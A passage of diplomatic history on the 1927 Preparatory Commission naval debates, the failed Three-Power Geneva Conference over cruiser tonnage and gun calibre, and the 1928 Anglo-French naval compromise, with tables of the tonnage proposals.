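The Commission took up the naval clauses in the first week of April. On the eve of the debate, Gibson warned Washington that the Commission was moving too fast for careful work or for "any effort at negotiation or compromise". Delegations had to state their views on every point, he said, in case the discussion closed before anyone had heard them. He also thought some governments already expected failure and were looking for someone to blame, most likely the United States. The meetings were all public, so delegates who might have given way in private would have had to do it in front of the press.

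The debate began with a French proposal to limit the number of men in each navy, as the Commission meant to do for armies. A cable headed *Rival Navies* reported Cecil's answer that a limit on ships would limit crews automatically, since a navy gains nothing from men it has no ships for. Paul-Boncour replied that sailors had also fought on land in the war as landing parties, and that a state could disguise soldiers as sailors if the convention ignored one of the services. The Americans and Japanese sided with Cecil, the Germans and Swedes with Paul-Boncour. Cecil then surprised the meeting by announcing that he had telegraphed for new instructions and could not continue. Paul-Boncour remarked somewhat sarcastically that this was the second time.

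While he waited, Cecil moved on to ships. He reminded the Commission that Britain depended on imported food, then said his government wanted an agreement that would prevent competition, let every nation know its neighbours' naval strength, and remove the element of surprise. He thought the only effective way to do this was to fix the number of ships in each category.

Paul-Boncour answered that France had a special need for smaller ships. According to The Spectator, which disagreed with him, the French also argued that a navy of submarines and destroyers proved France had no aggressive plans, because such ships could not carry war into distant waters. That argument might have reassured Japan or the United States, but not Britain, which lay within easy reach of French ports.

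The Japanese delegate, Sato, supported the British draft's limits by category but opposed fixing the size of ships within each one. He may have objected because Japan had 10,000-ton cruisers on order and Cecil had said the year before that governments should agree to build smaller ones. The disagreement attracted little attention compared with the quarrel with France, but it meant that the supporters of category limits had not agreed on what those limits should cover.

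The Swedish delegate then suggested a scheme in three parts. Every nation would accept a limit on its total tonnage, the great powers would also accept limits by category, and all would publish their building programmes in advance. The plan suited Sweden, because a small navy would stay free to choose its ships. It was also reasonable, because a small navy that changes its mix of ships can add only a few submarines, while a large one can add dozens. But it would have subjected France and Italy, as great powers, to the category limits they opposed. The suggestion still improved the mood, and the Commission adjourned when Paul-Boncour promised a new proposal.

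### Three columns, four categories and a year's notice

Paul-Boncour's revised plan kept the two columns of totals and added a third. Each state would now enter:

1. the total tonnage it considered indispensable for its security and national interests;
2. the total it considered itself obliged to attain before the convention expired;
3. the way it proposed to divide the second total among four categories.

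The categories were capital ships, aircraft carriers, surface vessels of less than 10,000 tons, and submarines. A state could transfer tonnage between them whenever it considered this indispensable, but it had to inform the Secretariat at least one year before laying the keels of the ships concerned.

This was a real concession, because France had refused for a year to name any figure by type and now offered to publish one for submarines. The plan also adopted the three Swedish ideas of totals, categories and advance notice. But each state would judge for itself whether a transfer was indispensable, and the plan set no limit on the amount transferred (m in the earlier notation). Once the notice period ended, the total would be the only limit on the state.

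The table applies the plans to the invented navy of 300,000 tons, which has 50,000 tons of submarines.

| Plan | What the convention would fix | How the state could change its mix of ships | Most 1,000-ton submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Number and tonnage of each type | No provision for transfer | 50 |
| Swedish, for a great power | A total, and a tonnage for each type | No provision for transfer | 50 |
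| French, revised | A total, and a declared division into four categories | Freely, after one year's notice | 300 |
| Italian | A total | Freely, with six months' notice of each ship | 300 |

The French and Italian plans set the same legal maximum, but rivals would have learned more under the French one. Under the Italian plan, a rival would learn about new ships one at a time and would never see the state's overall building plan. Under the French plan, it would know from the start how the state meant to divide its tonnage, and would hear of any change a year before work began. Since the first submarines would take another year to build, the rival would have two years to respond.

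The delay would also slow a determined builder a little. If the invented navy had to wait a year before it began replacing worn-out surface ships with submarines, it would have about 100 submarines after five years instead of 112. A government could shorten the delay by announcing a large transfer early and deciding later whether to use it.

The third category put cruisers and destroyers together, so a state could replace forty destroyers of 1,500 tons with six large cruisers without notifying anyone. Read literally, it also left out cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, the size every major navy was then building. The drafters presumably meant ships of 10,000 tons or less.

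### Why Britain and Italy both refused

On 11 April Cecil told the Commission that the revised plan was unacceptable and that Britain would keep to its own draft. The Waikato Times' *Disarmament Problem* (1927) reported that, besides his complaint about competition in size and guns, his reason was that Britain regarded it as vital not to disturb the Washington settlement, which he said was working smoothly.

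The French plan did overlap with the Washington settlement, because capital ships and carriers were two of the plan's four categories and a state could move tonnage into them as well as out. France might have claimed the right to exceed its 175,000 tons of capital ships by giving up destroyers. The Washington treaty would still have bound France, and a sentence forbidding such transfers would have removed any doubt. Paul-Boncour's answer suggests that he could have accepted one, since he cared about the other classes, which were also the ones Britain feared. He said that France had accepted a great disproportion at Washington and could not let anyone restrict its freedom in the remaining classes.

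A year's notice met Cecil's demand for publicity and much of his demand for an end to surprise, but it could not stop France from building the submarines. France would give any figure as long as it could change it later, but Britain wanted one that France could not change on its own. A limit on the size of transfers would have been a compromise, but neither side seems to have proposed one in April 1927.

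Italy refused for another reason. The French text also distinguished between a state's home fleet and its colonial fleet. The Italian delegate, General De Marinis, said that his government could not discuss dividing its navy between home and colonial defence. The distinction would have helped France, which could have used its large empire to justify a large colonial fleet on top of its home fleet. Italy, with four colonies, could not have claimed as much. The first column, in which each state stated its own needs, posed the same risk to Italy's claim to equality.

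Two days later Paul-Boncour dropped the distinction, according to the Evening Star's *Disarmament* (1927). Cecil also made a concession, saying Britain would accept limits on naval and air personnel if everyone else did and if the dominions could decide for themselves. Neither step brought agreement on ships. Italy no longer had its stated objection to the French plan but still held to its own plan, which suggests that the colonial clause was never its only objection. The Commission gave up hope of a naval agreement and decided to adjourn for a week, then write a report on what its members had and had not agreed.

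The same session did combine a British and a French method for aircraft. Britain wanted to limit the number of machines and France their total horsepower, and Cecil recorded in *Headway* that the Commission adopted both limits almost unanimously. Each limit ruled out something that the other allowed, so both governments got part of what they wanted. The Commission could not repeat this for ships, because category limits that add up to the total already enforce it. Without a right to transfer tonnage between categories, adopting both the French total and the British category limits would have had the same effect as adopting the British method alone.

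### The end of the session

Some British officials were not sorry about the result. Cecil complained to Chamberlain that the navy minister, Bridgeman, had shown "malevolent neutrality" throughout and had said in private that he would be glad to see the talks end. The Evening Star quoted the *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent, who wrote that the government expected more from Coolidge's June conference than from theoretical discussions in which powers without navies solemnly voted. Gibson suspected that Cecil thought the same way. Fanning disagrees and finds that Cecil cared about the Commission at least as much as about Coolidge's conference. But the British government still had that conference ahead of it, so it lost little by refusing a compromise in April.

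The Commission finished its first reading at the end of the month with a long text that set out the alternative versions side by side where members disagreed. The League of Nations Union complained in the May issue of *Headway* that nobody in England could tell what had happened, even though every meeting had been public. As far as the Union could make out, there was no agreement at all on navies.

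By June, Cecil was more hopeful. In *Headway* he described the French offer, without criticising it, as a plan under which each country would declare its intentions by category and could change them on a year's notice. He wrote only that the Commission had not reached final agreement on it, and he expected the relatively few open questions to be settled in the autumn. His tone was milder than in April, but it is hard to know whether he had changed his mind or was encouraging a friendly audience. The French offer remained open until 1928. By then, Sartiges told Washington in *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*, it had become clear that the plan still divided the Commission on principle.

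American officials told reporters that the long recess would help, because the three-power conference in June would answer many of the naval questions first. The conference could settle questions about cruiser numbers and sizes, but very little about the choice between one total and several limits. The three governments attending all favoured limits by type, and the two that opposed them had declined to take part.

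## June to August 1927: the Geneva conference fails over cruisers

The Three-Power Conference opened in the League's council room at Geneva on 20 June 1927, with Gibson in the chair. France sent a mission to gather information and Italy sent unofficial observers, but only the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated. All three accepted limits by category, but they soon disagreed about cruisers in much the same way that the Preparatory Commission had disagreed about whole fleets. The Americans wanted a single total for cruisers, much as France wanted one for whole navies. Each navy could use its total for ships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the most the Washington treaty allowed. The British wanted to cap the number of these large cruisers and make every other new cruiser smaller, with 6-inch guns.

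### The opening proposals

Gibson proposed a total tonnage for each type of ship, in the Washington ratio of 5:5:3. *Three Power Naval Conference*, in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, gives the figures.

| Type | United States and Britain, tons each | Japan, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers (3,000 to 10,000 tons) | 250,000–300,000 | 150,000–180,000 |
| Destroyers (600 to 3,000 tons) | 200,000–250,000 | 120,000–150,000 |
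| Submarines | 60,000–90,000 | 36,000–54,000 |

He added that the United States would go as low as Britain and Japan would accept. His plan also let each navy count its cruisers and destroyers together while it came down to its limits, against a combined limit of 550,000 tons at the upper figures (330,000 for Japan), and choose which ships to scrap. It could replace ships of either type only within that type's own limit.

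Bridgeman, who led the British delegation with Cecil, proposed limits on individual ships without naming any totals: 1,400 tons for destroyers, 1,750 for the larger ships that led destroyer flotillas, and either 1,600 or 600 for submarines, all with guns of 5 inches at most. He would apply the 5:5:3 ratio only to 10,000-ton cruisers, once the conference had settled their number. Every later cruiser would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. He also wanted to make battleships smaller and keep them in service longer, but the Americans refused to discuss battleships without France and Italy.

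*The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) reproduces a table of cruiser numbers that the British Admiralty's naval staff had drawn up in April. The staff allowed five cruisers for every three capital ships, which came to 25 each for Britain and the United States and 15 for Japan. They then added cruisers to protect trade, based on the length of each country's sea routes and the traffic on them: 45 for Britain, 22 for the United States and 6 for Japan. The totals were 70, 47 and 21. Japan would have had 30 per cent of the British number, half the proportion it had accepted in capital ships.

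Admiral Saito, for Japan, proposed that no country adopt new building programmes. Each navy's limit would depend on the ships it already had, was building or had authorised, which would have preserved Japan's lead over the United States in cruisers. The Japanese also hoped for 70 per cent of the American and British tonnage, but did not say so at first. Their plan allowed "special adjustments", such as letting the United States replace destroyers with cruisers. This was a transfer between categories, although Japan had supported category limits in the Commission.

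### Seventy cruisers or 400,000 tons

On 28 June the British revealed that they wanted 70 cruisers, 15 of 10,000 tons and 55 smaller ones, totalling about 600,000 tons. That was twice the upper limit of Gibson's range. Fanning gives the exact figures under discussion as 607,950 tons for Britain and 511,945 for the United States. Fifteen ships of 10,000 tons and 55 of 7,500 make only 562,500 tons, so the British total must have included something else, perhaps old ships kept past their normal age.

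The State Department told its delegates on 2 July to accept no more than 400,000 tons of cruisers. Three days later Admiral Jones presented a plan that allowed each of the two larger navies that total until the end of 1936. The United States could have 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons each, and the remaining 150,000 tons could go to smaller ships that also carried 8-inch guns. Bridgeman took the plan as an ultimatum, and Jones worried afterwards that it had sounded like one.

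The American figure of 400,000 tons was slightly more than the total for the cruisers Britain already had or was building, which was about 380,000 tons. But most of the existing ships were small. The 48 cruisers in service in February 1927 averaged about 5,000 tons. As Britain replaced them with ships of 7,500 tons, the same total would allow fewer cruisers. The table shows what each side could build.

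| Cruiser fleet | Ships | Tons | Ships that could carry 8-inch guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 10,000 tons | 40 | 400,000 | 40 |
| 25 of 10,000 and 20 of 7,500, under the American plan | 45 | 400,000 | 45 |
| 12 of 10,000 and 37 of 7,500, under British gun rules | 49 | 397,500 | 12 |
| 12 of 10,000 and 46 of 6,000, under British gun rules | 58 | 396,000 | 12 |
| 12 of 10,000 and 58 of 6,000, under British gun rules | 70 | 468,000 | 12 |
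| 15 of 10,000 and 55 of 7,500, the first British claim | 70 | 562,500 | 15 |

The last two rows contain the same number of ships but differ by almost 95,000 tons. The British could therefore reduce their total substantially without giving up any cruisers, provided everyone built small ones. In July they did so by lowering the maximum for the smaller type from 7,500 to 6,000 tons. Hansard (1927) records the Admiralty's explanation that it wanted to keep the total tonnage down.

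Britain may not have needed 70 cruisers. Admiral Jellicoe, New Zealand's delegate at Geneva and its former governor-general, defended the number in public on 14 July. He subtracted 25 cruisers for work with the battle fleet and 12 that would be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left 33 to guard 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one for every 2,500 miles. Fanning points out that this proved the opposite of what Jellicoe intended, since one ship cannot protect 2,500 miles of ocean and no plausible number of cruisers would have been enough. Churchill, who had to find the money as chancellor of the exchequer, did not accept that 70 was the minimum either. The Admiralty still treated the number as fixed, and every British proposal in July started from it.

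### Why equal tonnage did not satisfy either side

The Americans wanted parity with Britain, and at the end of June Bridgeman seemed to grant it. He told the Associated Press that Britain did not deny the American right "to build up to an equal figure in any type of warship". But two navies with 400,000 tons of cruisers each could have very different fleets, and each government could argue that the other's would be stronger.

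The British objected that the American plan would leave them with either too few cruisers or cruisers with smaller guns. Marine Review (1927), an American shipping magazine, quoted a British writer who said that Britain's freedom to build fifty cruisers of 5,000 tons would not offset twenty-five American ones of 10,000 tons. In a war, the writer said, that "paper balance would be absolutely unreal", because the fifty small ships would be scattered along the trade routes and any of them might meet a ship that fired shells two and a half times as heavy. Ministers in London added that the United States had no such routes to guard and could concentrate its cruisers wherever it liked. Churchill argued that Britain needed its navy to survive while the United States wanted one for prestige, so accepting equality would in effect mean accepting American supremacy.

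The Americans objected to the 6-inch gun. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large cruisers for their range. Britain also had more than forty fast liners. According to Time's *Cruiser Crux*, the Americans feared that a 7,500-ton limit would make these liners potential cruisers, because a liner could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones. If both navies had 12 large cruisers and 58 small ones, Britain could add its liners in wartime and the United States could not match them.

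Neither American argument was as strong as it sounded. The Admiralty calculated that a 7,500-ton cruiser could travel 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed. Kellogg privately thought that the United States could operate small cruisers from its mainland ports and Hawaii, though he deferred to his naval advisers. When the British called small cruisers defensive, Kellogg cited the German cruiser *Emden*, a small ship that had been the most effective raider of the war (Evening Post, 1927). His reply was fair, but it also suggested that small cruisers were worth having. Bridgeman noted in his diary that the Americans seldom raised the argument about liners in the full meetings, and he doubted that they believed it themselves.

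Szudarek thinks the main cause of the dispute was blockade. In wartime, Britain expected to use many small cruisers to stop neutral ships trading with its enemies. The Americans expected to be neutral and wanted cruisers strong enough to get their trade through. This explains why they insisted on 8-inch guns more firmly than the arguments about range and liners justified, and why they never gave the British a list of their needs. According to the newspaper report *Thorny Problem*, Gibson told journalists who asked for such a list that it would only repeat the work of the strategists at Washington.

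The British stated their cruiser needs as absolute, but made them depend on what other countries built. Ministers reasoned that if the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, and Britain would then require more than 70. Austen Chamberlain wrote to Cecil that they were moving in a vicious circle. Beatty and some members of the Cabinet thought they could escape it by limiting only large cruisers, which would have left Britain free to build as many small ones as its trade required. Chamberlain told Cecil that he had no opinion on this. The Americans would not accept a treaty that limited the large cruisers they wanted but not the small ones Britain wanted.

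### How the figures moved in July

The delegates made quick progress on other ships. On 8 July the technical experts agreed on ship sizes of 1,500 tons for destroyers, 1,850 for flotilla leaders and 1,800 for submarines, all with 5-inch guns. Leaders could make up 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. The Spectator (1927) remarked that the sizes were slightly larger than the Admiralty considered necessary, so the British had given way. The experts did not agree on total tonnages for destroyers because the Americans and Japanese wanted to settle cruisers first.

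These were the main cruiser proposals, most of them from the British records that Szudarek used. The totals apply to Britain and the United States separately.

| Date and source | Ships counted | Total, tons | Japan, tons | 10,000-ton cruisers | Other new cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June, United States | Cruisers | 250,000–300,000 | 150,000–180,000 | No separate cap | Guns up to 8 inches |
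| 28 June, Britain | Cruisers | About 600,000 (British claim) | Not stated | 15 for Britain | 7,500 tons, 6-inch guns |
| 5 July, United States | Cruisers | 400,000 | Not stated | 25 for the United States | Guns up to 8 inches |
| 8 July, Japan | Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 | 300,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 July, junior delegates | Cruisers and destroyers | 550,000 | About 330,000 | 12, 12 and 8 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |
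| 17 July, Britain and Japan | Cruisers and destroyers | 500,000 | 325,000 | 12, 12 and 8 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |
| 28 July, Britain | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 590,000 | 385,000 | 12, 12 and 8 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |

In two weeks, the gap between Britain and the United States narrowed from 200,000 tons to about 65,000, or eleven small cruisers. At a private meeting before the public session of 14 July, Cecil suggested a limit of 400,000 tons until 1931. He and Bridgeman said that Britain could accept this, but would need at least 465,000 tons if the treaty ran until 1936. The higher figure is almost exactly the weight of 12 large cruisers and 58 of 6,000 tons, so the two men had probably kept all 70 ships and reduced their size. Cecil and Bridgeman may have been going beyond their instructions, since the Cabinet had rejected the American plan on 6 July. Other reports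 gave similar figures for Britain. The newspaper report *Whose Limits?* mentioned a plan to limit the age of cruisers to 24 years, which would have brought British tonnage to about 443,746, and *Time* wrote that both delegations could accept 450,000 tons as a basis.

The junior delegates then tried a different method. Their draft of 12 July gave cruisers and destroyers a combined total of 550,000 tons, the sum of the highest figures Gibson had proposed for the two types in June. Each navy could also keep old ships equal to 20 per cent of the total, which raised the ceiling to 660,000 tons. Bridgeman calculated that Britain could have 12 large cruisers, 60 small ones and 14 destroyer flotillas. At the senior delegates' meeting the next day, the Americans objected to the 6-inch gun and the 6,000-ton limit, and the Japanese said the total was too high.

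Gibson could be generous now that the British and Japanese were arguing about the amount. On 14 July he spoke of 450,000 to 550,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers together, and said that if Britain and Japan found a basis acceptable to both, he felt sure the Americans could complete the agreement. The number of large cruisers was open to negotiation once the powers had settled the total. The British took up his offer, and after two days of talks with the Japanese they produced a formula that gave Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each, the middle of Gibson's range, and Japan 325,000 tons, or 65 per cent of that. Each country could also keep old ships equal to 25 per cent of its total, which raised the British and American figures to 625,000 tons each. In early July the Evening Star had reported a British claim of 800,000 tons for the same two types.

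The Americans rejected the formula. They objected to Japan's higher ratio and to the 6-inch gun. They also disliked the allowance for old ships, because Britain's and Japan's old cruisers were newer than theirs. In a telegram of 19 July, Gibson reduced the American position to two essentials. The total must be only very slightly above the tonnage Britain had in use and under construction, and within it the United States must be free to build cruisers large enough for an effective battery of 8-inch guns. He wanted Washington to put both points to the British Cabinet because he thought Bridgeman still expected the Americans to give in eventually.

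Japan did not firmly support the formula either. MacVeagh, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported the vice-minister for foreign affairs as saying that the government had not agreed to it and still hoped for a lower total. Fanning writes that on 20 July Tokyo told Admiral Kobayashi, one of its naval experts, to ask for 70 per cent. But the Japanese delegates usually worked for a compromise, and the British and Americans both thought Japan would accept most terms that they agreed on.

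### The British Cabinet chooses the 6-inch gun

In London, Admiral Beatty and several ministers thought Bridgeman and Cecil were giving too much away. On 15 July the Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers and the heads of the armed services discussed strategy, told the two delegates that Britain could not accept a permanent limit on total tonnage "whether specified in classes or lumped together". This ruled out both the American method and the French one, except as a temporary arrangement. The delegates were dismayed, because they had already told the Americans several times that they accepted parity. On 19 July Baldwin summoned them home.

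The Cabinet considered offering a limit on large cruisers only, but recognised that this would end the conference at once. It revised the Anglo-Japanese formula instead, and Bridgeman presented the result at Geneva on 28 July. The new total was 590,000 tons, including 90,000 for submarines, which left the same 500,000 for surface ships as before. Each navy would be free to divide its total as it chose, within three limits. It could own no more than 12 large cruisers (8 for Japan) and 90,000 tons of submarines (60,000 for Japan), and flotilla leaders could make up no more than 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage.

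Three months after refusing the French plan for one total, Britain was thus proposing one total for everything except capital ships and carriers. The proposal capped large cruisers and submarines, which the British feared, but set no separate limit on the ships they wanted. A navy that built no destroyers or submarines could have had 12 large cruisers and 78 small ones. British support for category limits evidently depended on which ships the limits restricted, as did French support for letting each navy divide its tonnage freely.

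On 26 July ministers discussed what to do if the Americans refused the 6-inch gun. Six, including Bridgeman, Cecil and Chamberlain, wanted to let the delegates fall back on a short treaty until 1931 that allowed 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers. Ten, including Churchill, voted for a treaty to 1936 with the 6-inch gun and no fallback. The ten were concerned about cost and security. A 6,000-ton cruiser cost little more than half as much as a 10,000-ton one. If other countries built small cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain would have to do the same or accept that its own ships were out of date.

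When Gibson saw the proposals, he said he had no authority to sign any treaty that restricted new cruisers to guns below 8 inches. Bridgeman told London that the conference would break up if the Americans kept to this, and suggested an intermediate calibre of up to 7.5 inches. Beatty replied that a new type of gun would be inconvenient and expensive, and the Cabinet rejected the idea. Kellogg suggested a clause that would let any of the three powers call a new conference on cruisers at six months' notice and end the limits within a year if the talks failed. The British saw this as a way to make them sign on American terms, with 8-inch guns for all and a single limit on total cruiser tonnage.

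On 2 August the Japanese proposed, as a last attempt, a treaty that would run only until the end of 1931. Britain and Japan would complete the auxiliary vessels they had already approved and build no others, and the United States would promise not to exceed British strength. Britain and the United States could each have at most 12 large cruisers and Japan 8, while other cruisers could displace up to 8,000 tons. The British Cabinet was ready to accept this with amendments, mainly because it wanted to stay on good terms with Japan. The Americans would consider it only if Britain kept its cruisers within a total of 400,000 tons, which the British refused. On the morning of 4 August the Americans declined to sign an agreement on large cruisers, destroyers and submarines alone, since it would have left the other cruisers unlimited. The conference adjourned that day without a treaty.

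### Amount or division

The evidence of the last two days suggests that the conference failed over total cruiser tonnage. The condition the Americans set on 3 August was a tonnage figure, and Szudarek concludes that the two sides never had grounds for agreement on the total. He thinks Cecil was wrong to believe that a concession on guns would have led to an agreement.

On 3 August the Americans demanded the same limit Cecil had offered three weeks earlier, 400,000 tons until 1931. The Admiralty now opposed it with a new calculation. It told the Cabinet that under the Japanese plan 400,000 tons would hold only 12 cruisers of 10,000 tons and 35 of 8,000, a fleet of 47 instead of 70. The arithmetic was correct for a navy that had replaced all its old cruisers with ships of the maximum size, but Britain could not have done that by 1931, because its programme provided for only three new cruisers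 a year. It would still have had dozens of its present small ones. The Admiralty's real fear was that the limit would become a precedent, and that after 1931 other navies would build 8-inch cruisers that outclassed any 6-inch ships Britain had built in the meantime.

The total tonnage Britain needed therefore depended on how it was divided between large and small cruisers. If all three navies kept to at most 12 large cruisers and built the rest at 6,000 tons, Britain's 70 cruisers would total 468,000 tons. If others could build 8,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns and Britain had to match them, the total would rise to 584,000 tons. Matching 10,000-ton ships would raise it to 700,000. The gap between Britain and the American figure of 400,000 was 68,000 tons in the first case and 300,000 in the last. After the conference, Chamberlain wrote to the British ambassador in Washington that American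 insistence on the larger ship increased the tonnage Britain had to demand.

The American position did not depend in the same way on what rivals would build. Gibson had been willing to discuss anything from 450,000 to 550,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers together, and the State Department had already raised its cruiser limit from 300,000 to 400,000 tons, but it had made no comparable concession on the gun. The gun was also the deciding issue in the Cabinet vote of 26 July and in Gibson's refusal two days later. The two sides could probably have agreed on a total if they had first agreed what kinds of cruiser it would contain. They could not have settled the total first, as the Americans proposed, because the British did not know how many tons they needed until they knew what their rivals would build.

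One weakness in this conclusion is that the totals in the Anglo-Japanese formula looked close to Gibson's range only because they left out the old ships. With those included, Britain wanted 625,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers. The Americans might have kept resisting a total that high even after winning the argument about guns, because the Coolidge administration needed a treaty that visibly reduced navies and Congress was unlikely to pay for a much larger American fleet. So the two countries also disagreed about total tonnage, though by much less than the published figures suggested.

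### Poor preparation, the admirals, the Cabinet and a lobbyist

Many people at the time blamed the failure on a lack of preparation. The three governments held no preliminary talks. The State Department thought them unnecessary because Jones had returned from conversations at the Admiralty believing that Britain accepted parity in every type of ship. The Admiralty wanted its proposals to come as a surprise, and Baldwin forbade Cecil to mention them to the Americans in the spring. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Kellogg regretted that Hughes, the secretary of state who had dominated the Washington conference, was unlikely to attend, and said he knew of nobody else to invite.

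Chamberlain admitted afterwards that it had been a great mistake to begin without an exchange of ideas. Bridgeman thought that earlier disclosure would only have given American newspapers longer to attack the plan, and that the conference would probably never have met. Both may have been right. In talks in April, Kellogg would have learned about the 70 cruisers and the British about the 8-inch gun, so neither government would have announced positions that it could not easily abandon. But the talks would not have removed the disagreement, which persisted in July even though each side by then knew what the other wanted.

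Naval officers did more direct harm. Fanning observes that all three opening proposals followed the advice of admirals, and that the American officers outranked the diplomats who were supposed to lead them. In early July Gibson drafted a telegram recommending that the United States ask for 15 large cruisers instead of 25. The British had claimed 15 for themselves on 28 June, so this could have settled one of the main points. Jones and Rear Admiral Frank Schofield persuaded Gibson not to send it. Schofield later said that if the choice was between sacrificing national interests and breaking up the conference, "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". He also rewrote the telegram on the Anglo-Japanese formula, removing the arguments for making allowances for the other delegations.

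The admirals could not have prevailed unless politicians let them. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* says the governments nevertheless drew the lesson that specialists should only advise. Coolidge, on holiday in South Dakota, told Kellogg on 25 July that he did not think they should deviate from the American plan, and that he would be content to let others take responsibility for rejecting it. In London the navy minister, Bridgeman, was more willing to compromise than the finance minister, Churchill. Even Beatty told the Cabinet that the Admiralty might consider 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers if the others refused 6-inch guns. The Spectator's *Geneva* (1927) reported that Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, did not blame the naval experts. He advised leaving the United States out of account in British building plans if agreement proved difficult, a decision for politicians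 rather than admirals.

The division in the British Cabinet mattered mainly because it left the delegates without a fallback position. On 3 August three ministers, including Churchill, threatened to resign if Britain gave way on the 6-inch gun, and Cecil threatened to resign if it did not. Baldwin was in Canada, and Chamberlain, acting in his place, at one point held three of the resignations. Cecil resigned on 9 August, too late to affect the conference, but his resignation persuaded many Americans that the British government was to blame for its failure.

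Historians still disagree about who was to blame for the failure. Szudarek quotes one who holds Churchill and Beatty largely responsible, another who blames the British government almost entirely, and a third who gives "the lion's share" of the blame to the United States. A change of policy in London alone might not have been enough. If the Cabinet had adopted Cecil's views in full, with 8-inch guns allowed and 400,000 tons until 1931, it would have met both of Gibson's essentials and left the Americans little to refuse. But ten British ministers considered those terms worse than no treaty. A smaller American concession, such as the 15 large cruisers in Gibson's unsent telegram, might have given the other six a better case.

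William Shearer became the best-known culprit for the conference's failure, though the case against him is the weakest. Shipbuilding executives hired Shearer, an American publicist, in March 1927, when a treaty threatened to cost them up to $54 million in cruiser orders. In Geneva he passed as a journalist, gave reporters technical tables and circulated daily attacks on the British. The British delegation asked for the police file on him. Fanning finds that he made little difference to the negotiations. American officers dined with him but told him nothing important, and French journalists, not Shearer, first published the large British tonnage figure. Shearer may have worsened the mood in the American press, but he was arguing for a policy that the American delegation already supported.

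The gun dispute soon affected building programmes. In November the British government laid down only one of the three cruisers it had planned for the year. Churchill had pressed for the reduction, expecting American opinion would not support a large programme. On 14 December the chairman of the naval committee in the House of Representatives introduced a $740 million plan for 71 ships, including 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons, the number Jones had asked for on 5 July.

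## 1928 and 1929: the Anglo-French compromise fails and Washington accepts transfer

While Congress considered the new cruisers, Britain and France tried to end the quarrel that had divided the Preparatory Commission since 1926. John Loudon, the Commission's Dutch chairman, had asked governments in April 1927 to reconcile their views in private before the second reading of the draft convention. On 9 March 1928 Chamberlain took the matter up with Briand, who was now the French foreign minister.

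The two governments had something to trade because they also disagreed about armies. France had conscription, so it could recall a large number of trained men from civilian life. Britain, which had a small professional army, wanted the convention to count these reserves, and France refused. Chamberlain told Briand that Britain could give way on the reserves only if he could point to a similar French concession on ships. Toynbee (1929), in *Survey of International Affairs 1928*, traces this bargain to an assumption Cecil had voiced, that limits on armies mainly concerned the countries with big armies and limits on navies mainly concerned those with big navies. Toynbee objects that the Germans, whom the peace treaty had disarmed, had at least as much interest in the size of their neighbours' armies.

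Chamberlain brought a new Admiralty plan with six classes: capital ships, aircraft carriers, cruisers of 7,000 to 10,000 tons, smaller surface ships, submarines, and small vessels exempt from any limit. Outside the first two classes, a state could move tonnage from a higher class to a lower one, up to a maximum share for submarines. Navies of up to 80,000 tons could ignore the classes. A year after refusing the French plan, the British had thus accepted transfer, but in one direction only. A navy could replace large cruisers with small ones but could not use transfer to exceed its limit on large cruisers.

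According to Hall, this did not satisfy the French. In June Briand suggested basing each navy's limit for smaller ships on the length of its sea routes, which would also have given France more than Italy. Admiral Madden, the head of the Royal Navy, told the Cabinet that the volume of trade and the position of the routes mattered as much as their length.

Captain Deleuze, a French naval expert at Geneva, proposed the idea that succeeded. He pointed out that Britain, Italy and others planned to arm merchant ships in wartime, so it was "obviously impossible to limit ships with 6-inch guns and below". He concluded that the treaty should limit only surface ships with bigger guns. The Admiralty, which had wanted freedom to build small cruisers, quickly agreed, and Chamberlain formally accepted what he took to be a French offer. Deleuze had been speaking only for himself and, Hall writes, nearly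 lost his post. But the French government saw the advantages for its army and adopted the idea, with additions. The two governments completed the agreement in an exchange of notes that ended on 28 July 1928.

### Four limited classes and no limit on the rest

Chilton, in *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State*, informed Washington that limits would apply to four classes of ship:

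1. capital ships, defined as in the Washington treaty;
2. aircraft carriers of over 10,000 tons;
3. surface ships of 10,000 tons or less with guns above 6 inches and up to 8 inches;
4. submarines of over 600 tons.

The Washington treaty already covered the first two classes for the five powers. For large cruisers and large submarines, the disarmament conference would set the same maximum tonnage for every country. Each country would then name its own limit within that maximum and promise not to exceed it. Chilton did not mention other ships, but Sartiges stated outright in the French note that vessels outside the four classes would have no limit.

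The compromise was therefore looser than either method that Britain and France had defended in 1927. It set no overall total and limited only some categories of ship. If every submarine counted toward the limit, the invented navy with 50,000 tons of submarines could own 83 boats of 600 tons. Under a single total of 300,000 tons, it could own 500 if it gave up every other ship. Under the compromise, it could fill its 50,000 tons with larger submarines and then build as many 600-ton boats as it could afford.

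Britain gained a limit on the 8-inch cruisers it feared and freedom to build the small cruisers it wanted. In return it gave up its demand to count French reserves and its hope of limiting small submarines. It also accepted that France, Italy and Japan could claim as many large cruisers as Britain. France got its way on reserves, won equality on paper with the largest navies in two classes, and could build small submarines without limit. It accepted binding figures for its large cruisers and large submarines. It also gave up the single total, which it had defended for two years on the grounds that a navy should be free to divide its tonnage. That total would have counted every submarine, and France dropped it once the small submarines it wanted most were exempt.

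Britain's acceptance of the submarine clause is the hardest part of the compromise to explain. British Cabinet minutes record that submarines of 600 tons or less would be free of limits "on the theory that they were defensive in character". Small submarines have too short a range to threaten a distant country, but French Channel ports were close to British shipping. Lord Thomson, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in November that Britain had given away a great deal for very little. He found it hard to believe that British naval experts would accept unlimited small French submarines unless they imagined that the two navies would be on the same side, according to Hansard's *Naval armaments anglo french proposals*.

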